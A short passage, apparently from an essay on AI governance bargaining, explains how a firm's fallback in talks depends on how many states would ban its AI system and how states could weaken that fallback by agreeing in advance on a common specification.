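Firms and states also have different fallbacks. A state can ban a system on its own territory, but it may have no protection from one that operates abroad. A firm can release a system wherever the law allows, so its disagreement payoff depends on how many states would ban it. F would lose 60 million of its 70 million users if A banned the system, but none if only C did. The states could therefore weaken the firm's fallback by agreeing, before talks with it begin, that none of them will allow the system without a common specification.
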